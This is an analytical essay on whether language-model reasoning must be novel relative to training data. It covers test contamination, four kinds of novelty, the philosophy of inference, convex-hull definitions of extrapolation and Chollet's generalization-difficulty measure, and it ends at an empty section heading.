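# Does reasoning require novelty relative to the training data?

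## The question and the four things that can be new

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such programs now solve many problems in arithmetic, logic and programming that people solve by reasoning. Some researchers say that the models solve them by reasoning too, while others say that they draw on similar problems, or on ready-made methods, in the enormous body of text they learned from. The sceptics usually assume, often without saying so, that an answer counts as reasoning only if something about it is new relative to that text. Writers differ on what has to be new, so two of them can agree on every fact about a correct answer and still disagree about whether it took reasoning.

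### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, for its strength. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its training examples. Engineers do not write rules for subtraction or grammar into the model. The training examples are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is small when p is close to 1. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this penalty.

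Much of the dispute starts with this penalty. If the training text contains "7 - 4 = 3", a model can reach a low penalty on the "3" because its weights store that line, or because they implement a general way of subtracting that also works for 912 - 47. The output on this line looks the same in both cases.

Developers train a model in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute published all the training data. The team first pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). It then trained them on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion to prepare them for long documents. The last stage, fine-tuning, began with example requests and good responses to them, went on to pairs of a better and a worse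 response, and ended with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts at a problem and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The term "training data" covers the material from all of these stages.

Some models, including Olmo 3 Think, write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why this helps. For each token, the model passes its input through a fixed number of layers once, so it cannot spend more steps on a harder problem. When it writes down an intermediate result, later tokens can build on that result, and the number of steps can grow with the problem. An observer can also inspect the steps. However, their presence does not prove that the model worked anything out, because a model can reproduce a worked solution that it has stored.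 Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included such traces in Olmo 3's training data, even before fine-tuning.

### Why a separate test set no longer settles the matter

To guard against stored answers, machine learning researchers have long split their data into a training set and a test set, training the model on the first and scoring it on the second. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this the field's "one simple trick". A model that had only stored its training set would do badly on the test set.

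Test items can be kept out of the training data if somebody controls both. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) points out that the designer of a test generally used to specify both. Now model developers collect the training data, often without releasing it, while other people write the tests and often post them online. Zhang and colleagues list three ways test items then get into training data. A web crawl can pick up the published test. The test's writers may have built it from material that was already public, such as Wikipedia articles. Or somebody runs the test through a company's online service, and the company stores the questions and trains a later model on them. Zhang and colleagues found that outsiders had enough information to judge the overlap for only nine of 30 models with results from before September 2024.

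Even developers who try to keep test items out of their training data struggle to do so. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining data at one token a second would take about 187,000 years, so developers have to search for test items with software, which can miss many of them. The Olmo team filtered its data, but Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic-puzzle test in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The team has since corrected the error. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, say that nobody can reasonably separate trillions of tokens from the standard tests any more.

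The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems likens a model trained on tasks similar to the test to a student who crammed for an exam. It proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them. That should make the ranking fairer, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular model worked out its answer, because every model will then have trained on similar tasks.

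Four terms recur in arguments about this, and people often run them together.

A model memorizes particular training items when it stores them in a way that lets it reproduce them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unintended memorization, which is the information a model stores about a specific dataset, from generalization, which is the information it stores about the process that generated the data.

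Retrieval means answering by recalling a stored answer or solution instead of working it out. Memorization makes retrieval possible but not certain, since a person who knows 12 × 12 by heart can still multiply it out. Some writers extend the term to "approximate retrieval", which Spiesberger and colleagues summarize as the view that some outputs are blends of nearby training documents. On that view, even an answer that no document contains might count as retrieved.

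Contamination means that test problems, or versions of them, are in the training data. Contamination alone doesn't show what the model did with those problems, though its scores can suggest an answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 programming-contest problems it was given and none of the more recent ones, although OpenAI had claimed there was no contamination.

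Generalization is success on items that are not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow when training on copies of some items in a test raises the score on the test's other items but not on related tests.

### One problem and four kinds of novelty

In a study of which training documents influence a model's answers, Ruis and colleagues gave a Cohere model the problem (7 - 4) * 7 and told it to think step by step. The model wrote that 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21, then gave the correct answer, 21. Whether anything about this output was new depends on what one looks for in the training data.

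One can search the training data for the answer. The number 21 appears on countless pages, so an answer is new only if no training text gives 21 as the answer to this problem. One must still decide whether an answer split across documents counts. Ruis and colleagues counted a document with "7 - 4 = 3" and another with "3 * 7 = 21" as together containing an answer. When they searched part of a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data, they found answers to single steps for 13 of their 20 arithmetic problems, but a full answer in a single document for only one problem. They expected that the search had missed more. A reader who requires the full answer in one document will therefore count more of the model's answers as new than a reader who accepts steps scattered across documents.

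Searching the training data for a problem differs from searching for its solution, since a worksheet may print a question without its solution. A problem is new if the training data contain neither the problem nor a near-duplicate. An exact copy is easy to recognize, but the filters that developers commonly use miss most semantic duplicates, which are training items with the same content in different words. For example, "Seven minus four, times seven" is a semantic duplicate of (7 - 4) * 7. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training item as a duplicate if it poses a more general problem and the same algorithm solves both. By that standard, (7 - 4) * 7 might not be new if the training data include an exercise in writing a program that evaluates bracketed expressions, even if no one had ever typed that particular expression.

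If only the specific numbers have to be new, novelty is easy to achieve. There are 729 problems of the form (a - b) * c with digits from 1 to 9, and trillions of tokens very probably contain them all. But with six-digit numbers there are about 7.3 × 10¹⁷ such problems, more than 120,000 for every token in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so almost any problem picked at random will be absent. A model that solves an absent problem cannot have copied the answer whole, but the method it used is one that children learn at school.

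The combination of steps can also be new, even if the numbers are not. The problem (7 - 4) * 7 needs subtraction, multiplication and the rule that brackets come first. Each is a procedure, a method that solves many problems of one kind. A combination is new when each procedure appears in the training data but they are never used together there. This combination is surely not new to a model that learned from the web, because school exercises use these steps together all the time. To make it new, a researcher would have to build a training set that never combines them.

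A new procedure is a method that does not appear in the training data. For example, the training data might explain what the sign * means but give no method for finding a product, and a model might work out that 3 * 7 is 21 by adding 7 + 7 + 7. One observer will say that the model found a way to multiply, and another will say that it only used addition twice, which is at most a new combination of old steps. Searching the data cannot settle this, because they disagree about which steps are basic, and almost any method looks like a combination when divided into small enough steps. Reinforcement learning adds a harder case, because a method may first appear in the model's own attempts during training. No person wrote the method down, but the model learned from it, so it is part of the training data by the time anyone tests the model.

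The table sets the same output, 21 with the two steps leading to it, against five imaginary training sets.

| What the training data contain | Is the answer new? | Is the problem new? | Is the joint use of the steps new? | Is a needed procedure new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(7 - 4) * 7 = 21", among many solved problems like it | no | no | no | no |
| "(7 - 4) * 7 = ?" on a worksheet without solutions, and solved problems such as "(9 - 2) * 5 = 35" | yes | no | no | no |
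| Solved problems such as "(9 - 2) * 5 = 35", but no version of "(7 - 4) * 7" | yes | yes | no | no |
| Subtraction, multiplication and brackets, but never in the same problem | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Subtraction, addition, brackets and the meaning of "*", but no method for finding a product | yes | yes | yes | yes, if repeated addition counts as a procedure of its own |

### The requirement in four strengths

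Somebody who says that reasoning requires novelty may thus be saying any of four things. A correct output counts as reasoning only if:

1. the answer to the problem does not appear in the training data (new answer);
2. neither the problem nor a near-duplicate of it appears there (new problem);
3. the procedures that the problem needs do not appear there in use together (new combination);
4. at least one procedure that the problem needs does not appear there at all (new procedure).

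For textbook exercises, the conditions get harder to meet in this order, but in other cases a model can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. A famous unsolved problem in mathematics appears many times in the training data, so a model that solved it would fail the requirement of a new problem, even though the answer, and possibly the method, would be new. Anyone who thinks the question is settled once the problem is found in the data has to explain why that should count against the model in this case.

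The usual practice of holding back a test set corresponds to requiring a new problem. Ruis and colleagues require less novelty than some other researchers do. They contrast retrieval with applying a learned procedure to different numbers, and they regard the latter as a generalizable way of reasoning, even though the method is familiar.

Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a new problem may not be enough to require reasoning. They compare two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school-style word problems and another that has seen 10,000. Solving the fourth may still take reasoning in several steps, they write, while solving the 10,001st can amount to completing a familiar pattern. Even if neither problem copies an earlier one, the second model has had far more practice with the type, and searching the training data for the test problem would not reveal that.

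*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to stating the stronger conditions. It pairs training and test problems in mathematics for three kinds of generalization. In the exploratory kind, the test applies a known procedure to a new and harder problem. For example, a model is trained to count the rectangles inside an octagon and then has to count them inside a twelve-sided figure. In the compositional kind, a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The transformative kind requires a different strategy. A model is trained to count five-letter words from a small stock of letters by going through the cases one at a time, and then has to find the number of words of length n when each of three letters is available n − 1 times. Going through the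 cases no longer works, but the model can count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen models on the training halves, the models improved notably on exploratory problems, to a limited extent on compositional ones, and little or not at all on transformative ones. This 2025 result is weak evidence of what later models can do.

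The experiment also shows how easily the meaning of "new" can shift. Counting everything and subtracting the unwanted cases was a new strategy relative to the problems on which Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models. But it is a standard technique in combinatorics and was very likely in the pretraining data, although Alibaba has not released the data that would confirm this. Even a perfect score on the transformative problems would therefore probably not have met the requirement of a new procedure relative to all the training data.

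## Is novelty evidence of reasoning, or part of what reasoning means?

People may require any of these four kinds of novelty for one of two reasons. On the evidential reading, novelty matters because it helps to rule out retrieval, since a model that had no solution to recall probably worked one out. On the constitutive reading, novelty is part of what reasoning is, so a model whose training data contain the answer has not reasoned, however it got there. The two readings usually lead to the same conclusion, but they differ when a model works out an answer that is also in its training data. This model reasoned on the evidential reading, though an observer will have trouble showing it, but not on the constitutive reading.

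### The two arguments

The evidential argument goes like this:

1. A model can produce a correct answer by reasoning or by retrieval.
2. The answer alone does not show which of these happened.
3. A model cannot retrieve a solution that its training data do not contain.
4. Therefore, a correct answer is better evidence of reasoning if the solution is missing from the training data than if it is there.

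Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model that reasons solves a certain problem 80% of the time. A model that tries to retrieve the solution succeeds 95% of the time if the solution is in its training data, and 5% of the time, by luck, if it is not. When the solution is missing, a correct answer is 16 times as likely from reasoning as from attempted retrieval (0.80 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds that the model reasoned by 16. When the solution is present, the factor is about 0.84 (0.80 / 0.95), which barely changes the odds. Finding the problem in the training data therefore removes most of the support a correct answer would have given for reasoning. It may also make retrieval more likely before the answer is considered, but it does not show that the model retrieved the solution.

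The constitutive argument needs different premises:

1. To reason is to reach a conclusion that one did not already have.
2. A model already has whatever its training data contain.
3. Therefore, a model that gives an answer from its training data has not reached a conclusion that it did not already have.
4. Therefore, it has not reasoned.

The opening premise has some appeal. Mitchell (2025), in *Artificial intelligence learns to reason*, asks how many sisters Martin has if his sister Julia has two sisters and one brother. She writes that the puzzle takes reasoning because you don't immediately know the answer (three) the way you know that Paris is the capital of France. But this contrast is about what the solver knows when the puzzle comes up, so someone who heard the answer years ago and forgot it still has to think.

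The claim that a model has whatever its training data contain is weaker still, because a model can be trained on a line and be unable to reproduce it. If the claim is narrowed to say that a model has whatever it can recall, the argument covers at most the answers the model could have recalled. And if the model worked out one of those answers instead of recalling it, it is hard to see why the unused memory should matter.

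### What Kambhampati and Mitchell require

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval". He writes that, unlike a database, a model rebuilds text word by word and has almost as much trouble with strict memorization as people do. So on his account, a new answer is poor evidence of reasoning.

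Kambhampati's group therefore used a different check to find out whether GPT-4 was planning or merely retrieving from a larger store of training data. GPT-4 had reached 30% accuracy in Blocks World, a standard exercise in which a program plans how to stack blocks into a given arrangement. Earlier models had done worse. The group disguised the names of the actions and objects but left the logic of the problems unchanged. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. This suggests that GPT-4 depended heavily on familiar wording, although strange names could also make a problem harder for a system that does reason. The result may also not hold for models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

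This treats novelty as evidence of reasoning, and so does Kambhampati's example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's analytical skill the first time an interviewer asked it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate studied the question banks.

His standard for reasoning doesn't require novelty either. He says that finding an approximate shortcut is not equivalent to reasoning unless one can establish from first principles that the shortcut gave the right result. A person could do that for an old problem as well as for a new one. He also proposes leaving "the actual planning" to conventional programs, which run algorithms that people wrote. If what these programs do counts as planning, he can't consistently demand a new procedure from a language model.

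He goes further when he writes that if developers fine-tune a model on planning problems with their solutions and its plans improve, they have only converted planning into approximate retrieval from memory. He is right that the improvement would not prove that the model can plan. But one would have to test whether fine-tuning gave the model a store of cases or a general method, for instance by disguising the names again. If the model passed that test, anyone who still called its planning retrieval because of how it was trained would have moved to the constitutive reading.

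Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also mostly treats novelty as evidence of reasoning. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she writes that contamination can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memorization, which is a claim about what the test measures. She also describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions accurately, in part because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. A network can use that cue on photographs it has never seen, so new test items do not rule out every shortcut.

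This is one reason new answers have not ended the dispute. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks, two months after an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

In Mitchell's description of reasoning, a reasoner must be *able* to handle new problems, but the problem at hand may be an old one. She writes in *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2023) that people typically take reasoning to require abstraction. Somebody who can reason about addition can solve 23 + 37 and any other addition problem, and can quickly learn to add in another number base. Her example in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) fits this view. A student who has memorized a textbook solution and fails on a slightly different version shows "performance without competence". A student who understands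 the principle can solve the textbook problem too, and is no less competent because the problem is in the textbook.

This looks like the most defensible way to include novelty in the meaning of reasoning. It makes new problems the natural test, while still allowing that a system can reason about old ones. It also makes reasoning a matter of degree, since an ability can extend a short or long way beyond the familiar cases. Mitchell accepts this, quoting an earlier study that found that memorization and reasoning can coexist on a continuum.

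In the Quanta interview, however, she says she doesn't know how to talk about transfer, the use of a skill outside the area where a system learned it, "when something's been trained on everything", especially in mathematics. On the evidential reading, this means that good tests are hard to find, but on the constitutive reading it would mean that the more mathematics a model was trained on, the less it could reason about mathematics, regardless of how it worked through a problem.

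### Definitions without a novelty clause

Nwadike and colleagues give the most explicit definitions in this literature. They say a model memorizes when it reproduces a sequence of tokens almost exactly, which usually fails if the wording changes much. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Even a person could not derive the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having seen it before. A model shows what they call comprehension when it answers from learned associations that still work when the question is paraphrased. When asked where Sammy would go to find people, for example, it can pick "populated areas" without intermediate steps.

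One definition describes reasoning as a search. A system turns the input x into an intermediate state s₁ = f₁(x), then turns that into s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on. It chooses each operation based on the state it has reached and stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, sₖ) = 1. For (7 - 4) * 7, the states could be "3 * 7" and "21", and the test could be that no operation remains. A longer expression would need more steps. A system that always carried out exactly two steps would not be reasoning by this definition, even if it got this problem right.

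The definition doesn't depend on whether x was in the training data. Success on new problems is also not sufficient for reasoning. For example, in some experiments a network fits its training examples early but succeeds on held-out ones only after much more training. Nwadike and colleagues class this as comprehension.

They also reject the idea that a reasoner must have an internal model of the world, because it confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. The same objection applies to the view that novelty is part of what reasoning means, although they do not draw that conclusion. They are less careful when they say that memorization or comprehension alone cannot answer a certain logic question. A model that had stored the question with its answer could answer it from memory, as their own discussion of contamination implies. It is safer to classify how a model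 answered a question on a particular occasion than to classify the question itself.

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) started a debate about the more general question of what it takes for a person to infer one thing from another. He is concerned with reasoning in which a person is aware, or can become aware, of why they move from some beliefs to others. He proposes a "taking condition", which, as quoted in Hlobil's *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. If hearing about Julia's family merely made someone think of the number three, they would not have inferred that Martin has three sisters.

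One way to explain this is that a person who infers is following a rule. John Broome, who commented on Boghossian's paper, also understands reasoning as rule-following. The idea threatens a regress. If following a rule means working out that it applies to the case at hand, that is another inference, which needs another rule. Boghossian doubts that moving the process below the level of the person avoids the regress. Wright (2012) agrees so long as the taking condition stands, but concludes that philosophers should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, would drop it too, because he thinks it cannot plausibly account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

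Other proposals focus on something else. Hlobil holds that a good account of inference must explain why it is odd to draw a conclusion while judging that the inference to it is bad. *Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) describes the core of inference as a transition between mental representations, guided by rules built into the architecture of the mind.

None of these conditions depends on whether the thinker has met the premises or the conclusion before, and some of them fit badly with a novelty requirement. A person can follow the same rule many times. If the rules are built into the mind's architecture, requiring a new procedure would exclude the transitions that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat as the core of inference. The taking condition might still exclude language models, if they cannot take one thing to support another, but it would then exclude them on both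 new and old problems.

### Two test cases

On Monday a student proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even. She writes the numbers as 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, adds them to get 2j + 2k + 2, and notes that this is 2(j + k + 1). By Friday she has forgotten the proof, so she works it out again and writes the same lines. She seems to have reasoned both times, but on the constitutive reading she reasoned only on Monday, because by Friday the proof was among the things she had learned from. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, distinguishes an inference from an argument. In these terms, she made the inference twice, though both proofs are the same argument.

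Now suppose that on Friday she copies Monday's page from memory without thinking about the algebra. This time she has not reasoned, although her history and the page she hands in are the same in both versions of Friday. Only the process differs, so whether she reasoned depends on the process.

A defender of the constitutive reading could say that the proof has to be new relative to what she still remembers. That gives the right verdicts, but only because "new" now means roughly that she could not recall the proof. There are also cases in between, where she recalls part of the proof, such as the trick of writing an odd number as 2k + 1, and reasons out the rest.

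In the other case, two models use the same process but have different training histories. Given (7 - 4) * 7, both subtract, then multiply, and write 21. The problem never appeared in Model A's training data, but it appeared once in Model B's, with its solution.

This is fairly plausible, because the training penalty changes the weights by an amount roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave the actual next token. If Model B could already do such sums before it trained on this line, it gave the correct tokens a probability close to 1, and the line barely changed its weights. Model B could then still solve the problem the way it would have if it had never seen the line.

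If novelty is part of what reasoning means, Model A reasoned and Model B did not. But if their computations are the same, we could not inspect them to find out which model had reasoned. Mitchell's practical reason for distinguishing reasoning from memorization is that the difference affects how far we can trust a model on unfamiliar tasks. If the models are alike in other respects too, that reason gives us no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

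One objection is that real models with different training data will seldom compute an answer in exactly the same way. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) reports that in models that write out a chain of thought, reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and jointly produce the answer. Having seen a problem may therefore make retrieval contribute more. This is a good reason to be suspicious of Model B's answer before examining how the model produced it, which supports the evidential reading. The study also introduces a training method that combines reinforcement learning with unlearning (deliberately removing knowledge from a model) to draw out more reasoning. The method would make little sense if retrieval were a fact about a model's past, because later training cannot change that past.

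Some people would still disagree about whether a model reasons even if everyone knew how it worked. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) describes training as teaching reasoning models to imitate the format of a reasoning process. A sceptic could accept that description and conclude that the models don't reason, but the paper, as its title indicates, counts the imitation as reasoning.

If whether a model reasons depends on the process it uses, researchers have to examine that process. Nwadike and colleagues recommend checking whether a chain of thought is valid, meaning that its steps are correct and consistent, and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. A researcher can test faithfulness by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, she might change "7 - 4 = 3" to "7 - 4 = 5" in the model's working, where the next step is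 to multiply the result by 7. If the model then writes 35, the written step was contributing to the answer. If it still writes 21, it may have got the answer from somewhere else, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Such tests are imperfect, and outsiders usually cannot inspect the leading models because the companies keep the weights private. Performance on new problems is therefore still useful evidence, even for someone who thinks only the process matters.

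### History and credit

The best reply in defense of the constitutive reading is that credit depends partly on history. Some words describe a thing partly by its past. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if a lamp could leave identical marks on the skin. "Discovery" is similar, since a mathematician who proves a theorem she read last year has not discovered it. Perhaps "reasoning" is also such a word, and Model B's past means that it isn't reasoning.

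Ordinary usage suggests that novelty is not part of what reasoning means. Examiners ask students to prove theorems already proved in their textbooks, and give marks for the reasoning. The student in the earlier example can work out her proof again on Friday, even though she cannot discover it again. If reasoning required novelty by definition, the requirement would also apply to people, who learn most of their methods from others, and few would accept that for the stronger kinds of novelty.

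Someone who replies that Model B deserves less credit for the same computation has also conceded the main point, that it performed the same computation. The remaining questions are which model did it first and how much help each had. These matter for deciding who gets credit for a new theorem, and for judging how efficiently a system learns, which is why François Chollet makes prior experience part of his definition of intelligence. But a system that needs an enormous number of examples to learn can still reason with what it has learned.

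## How distance from the training data can be defined

Anyone who requires novelty has to specify how to measure a problem's distance from the training data. Researchers often call a distant problem "out-of-distribution", and say that a model extrapolates when it solves one and interpolates when it solves a nearby one. These terms have no definite meaning until someone chooses a distance measure. For example, (17 - 4) * 7 differs from (7 - 4) * 7 by one character, by ten if one compares the first numbers, and not at all if one compares the methods.

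### The convex hull

The best-known formal definition is geometric. Each training example is represented as a list of d numbers, which makes it a point in d-dimensional space. The convex hull of these points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points x₁, ..., x_N, meaning that x = λ₁x₁ + ... + λ_N x_N, where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1. A model interpolates on an input x if x is in the hull and extrapolates if it is not.

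Each problem of the form (a - b) * c can be written as the point (a, b, c). The eight problems that use only the digits 1 and 9 are then the corners of a cube that contains all 729 problems with digits from 1 to 9. If a model trained on only those eight solved (7 - 4) * 7, it would be interpolating, because that point lies inside the cube. Solving (10 - 4) * 7 after training on all 729 seems a smaller achievement, but it would count as extrapolation because the point lies outside the cube.

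A few examples can enclose many new ones in three dimensions, but they almost never do in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem about N points chosen independently and uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. A new point chosen the same way is likely to fall inside the convex hull of these points only if N is more than about 2^(d/2)/d. This threshold is 1.1 × 10¹³ for d = 100 and 3.3 × 10¹⁴⁷ for d = 1000. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, counted as one point each, are about half the threshold for d = 100.

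*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Almost every new point is therefore close to the surface, where there are too many directions for the training points to surround it.

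Balestriero and colleagues also state that the chance of falling inside goes to 1 once N passes the threshold, but this doesn't follow from the theorem they cite, which is about whether all N points are corners of their own hull. Beyond roughly the threshold, at least one point probably isn't a corner, but one enclosed point among trillions doesn't make the next one likely to be enclosed. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) showed in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that with about (d/2x)^(d/2) points, a new point has a chance of e^(−x) of falling inside. For an even chance, x is about 0.69, and the formula gives roughly 10⁹³ points for d = 100 and more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ for d = 1000. Needing this many points strengthens the main conclusion.

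These results hold for points distributed uniformly in a ball, in the limit of large d, and neither photographs nor texts are distributed that way. Balestriero and colleagues therefore also tested real images by passing ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, through a trained neural network that describes each one with 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Since such networks classify new images very well, the researchers concluded that being inside the hull does little to predict whether a model will succeed.

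The result depends on which numbers describe the images. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of typical networks' last hidden layer into the few dimensions it uses, and found most test samples inside the hull in that space. He still doubted that the hull was the relevant criterion. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts both findings. Training data often lie along a curved surface, and a network can learn to flatten it, so a prediction can interpolate along the surface while extrapolating outside the hull.

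Another approach is to measure the distance from a test item to the nearest training data instead of using the hull. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) does this for sequences of text. It examines how badly models of a given kind that fit the training data perfectly can do on a sequence at most δ away from that data. These models all agree at δ = 0. If they disagree at a slightly larger δ, the training data do not determine what a model should predict there. This approach is closer than the hull to what people mean by novelty, but it still requires choosing how to measure δ. If δ counts changed words, for example, a paraphrase of a training problem can be further away than a different problem.

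### Do language models only interpolate?

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) say that a language model cannot reliably do a task that needs an output outside the convex hull of the training data, causal reasoning that the statistical patterns in the data do not capture, or information from after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. They expect performance to collapse beyond this novelty horizon, and argue that larger models and more data won't help. They accept using models for tasks inside it, such as summarizing literature and completing code.

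The hull condition is hard to satisfy in spaces with many dimensions. Kimuya and colleagues suggest placing the hull in a space such as that of token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They say these lists typically contain 512 to 8,192 numbers. For a list of length d = 512, 2^(d/2)/d is about 2.3 × 10⁷⁴. If passages of text behave even roughly like points in a ball, nearly every new passage is outside the hull, including a summary of an ordinary article. The condition would then rule out tasks that models do every day, including some that Kimuya and colleagues recommend giving them.

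If each point stood for a single token, every output would be inside the hull, because a model can write only tokens from a fixed vocabulary and practically all of these occur in its training data. The condition would then rule out nothing. A better option is to choose a space with few dimensions, as Bonnasse-Gahot did, but one then has to name the space and show that the task is outside the hull there. Kimuya and colleagues instead argue in words that no weighted average of texts about resistors, diodes and random noise could reproduce the behavior of the circuit they studied.

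Their experiment does not establish the point either. They had a GPT-5.2-class model write programs to simulate a short circuit with diodes that limit the voltage, then compared the simulated data with laboratory measurements. Some of the failures look real. Even when the prompt included the full experimental procedure, the program produced only voltages below 0.3 volts, while all the measured voltages were higher.

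The result they call most striking is less convincing. In the simulated data, voltage, current and resistance satisfied Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, compared with 6 × 10⁻³ in the laboratory data. They infer that the program did not generate voltage and current independently. But the prompt specified a computed resistance, and they write in their appendix that such programs typically add independent noise to the voltage and the current, then divide voltage by current. A resistance computed this way will always fit perfectly, even if the voltage and current were generated independently.

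Kimuya and colleagues also designed the task to meet all three of their conditions at once, so even if the model failed because the task was beyond its horizon, the failure can't show that the hull contributed.

### What the training data leave to be worked out

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He therefore needed a way to measure how much a task demands beyond what a system was given, and he used information theory to define one.

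Chollet first distinguishes degrees of generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by going through every possible game does not generalize, because it faces no uncertainty. Neither does a sorting program that has been proved correct, however many new lists it sorts. Local generalization means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labeled photographs. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, he thought only humans and perhaps other living things had achieved it.

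A situation can also be new to the system but not to its developer. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. He had worked out the abstract form of the puzzles himself and written the solution into the program. Chollet says that in such cases the developer solves the test, even if the program has never encountered that puzzle. He therefore wants test tasks to be unknown to both, and he designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC for this purpose. The same issue arises with a language model if its developer prepares thousands of practice exercises in the style of a test.

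Chollet's formula for generalization difficulty puts a number on the gap between training and test:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill on the test, and TrainSol is the shortest program that performs optimally on the training tasks. H(Sol) is the algorithmic complexity of Sol, which is the length of its shortest description. H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest description of Sol given TrainSol. The ratio H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol) is near 0 if TrainSol provides almost all the information needed to produce Sol, and near 1 if it provides almost none.

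Suppose that every training exercise multiplies by 7, as in (9 - 2) * 7, while test exercises can multiply by any digit. The shortest program that solves every training exercise subtracts and then multiplies by 7. To pass the test, it has to multiply by the third number instead of the fixed 7. If the test program takes 100 bits to describe and this change takes 10 bits (both figures are invented), the generalization difficulty is 10/100 = 0.1. With only two training exercises, the shortest program might just store the two answers. Nearly all of the test program would then be new, so the difficulty would be close to 1.

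This definition of novelty is demanding. Six-digit subtraction and multiplication have a difficulty near 0 for a model trained on the web, even if the exact numbers are new, because a program that predicted web text optimally would have to contain arithmetic. A task has a high difficulty only if it requires something like a new procedure.

Nobody can calculate the formula for a real language model, because no algorithm can compute H in general and nobody knows the shortest program that performs optimally on trillions of tokens. The formula also covers only the training and the test, not how a particular model got its answer. A model could retrieve the answer to a high-difficulty test if that answer had leaked into its training data.

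Chollet meant the formula to help measure intelligence, but even that use is open to doubt. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is nothing more than that efficiency.

### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole

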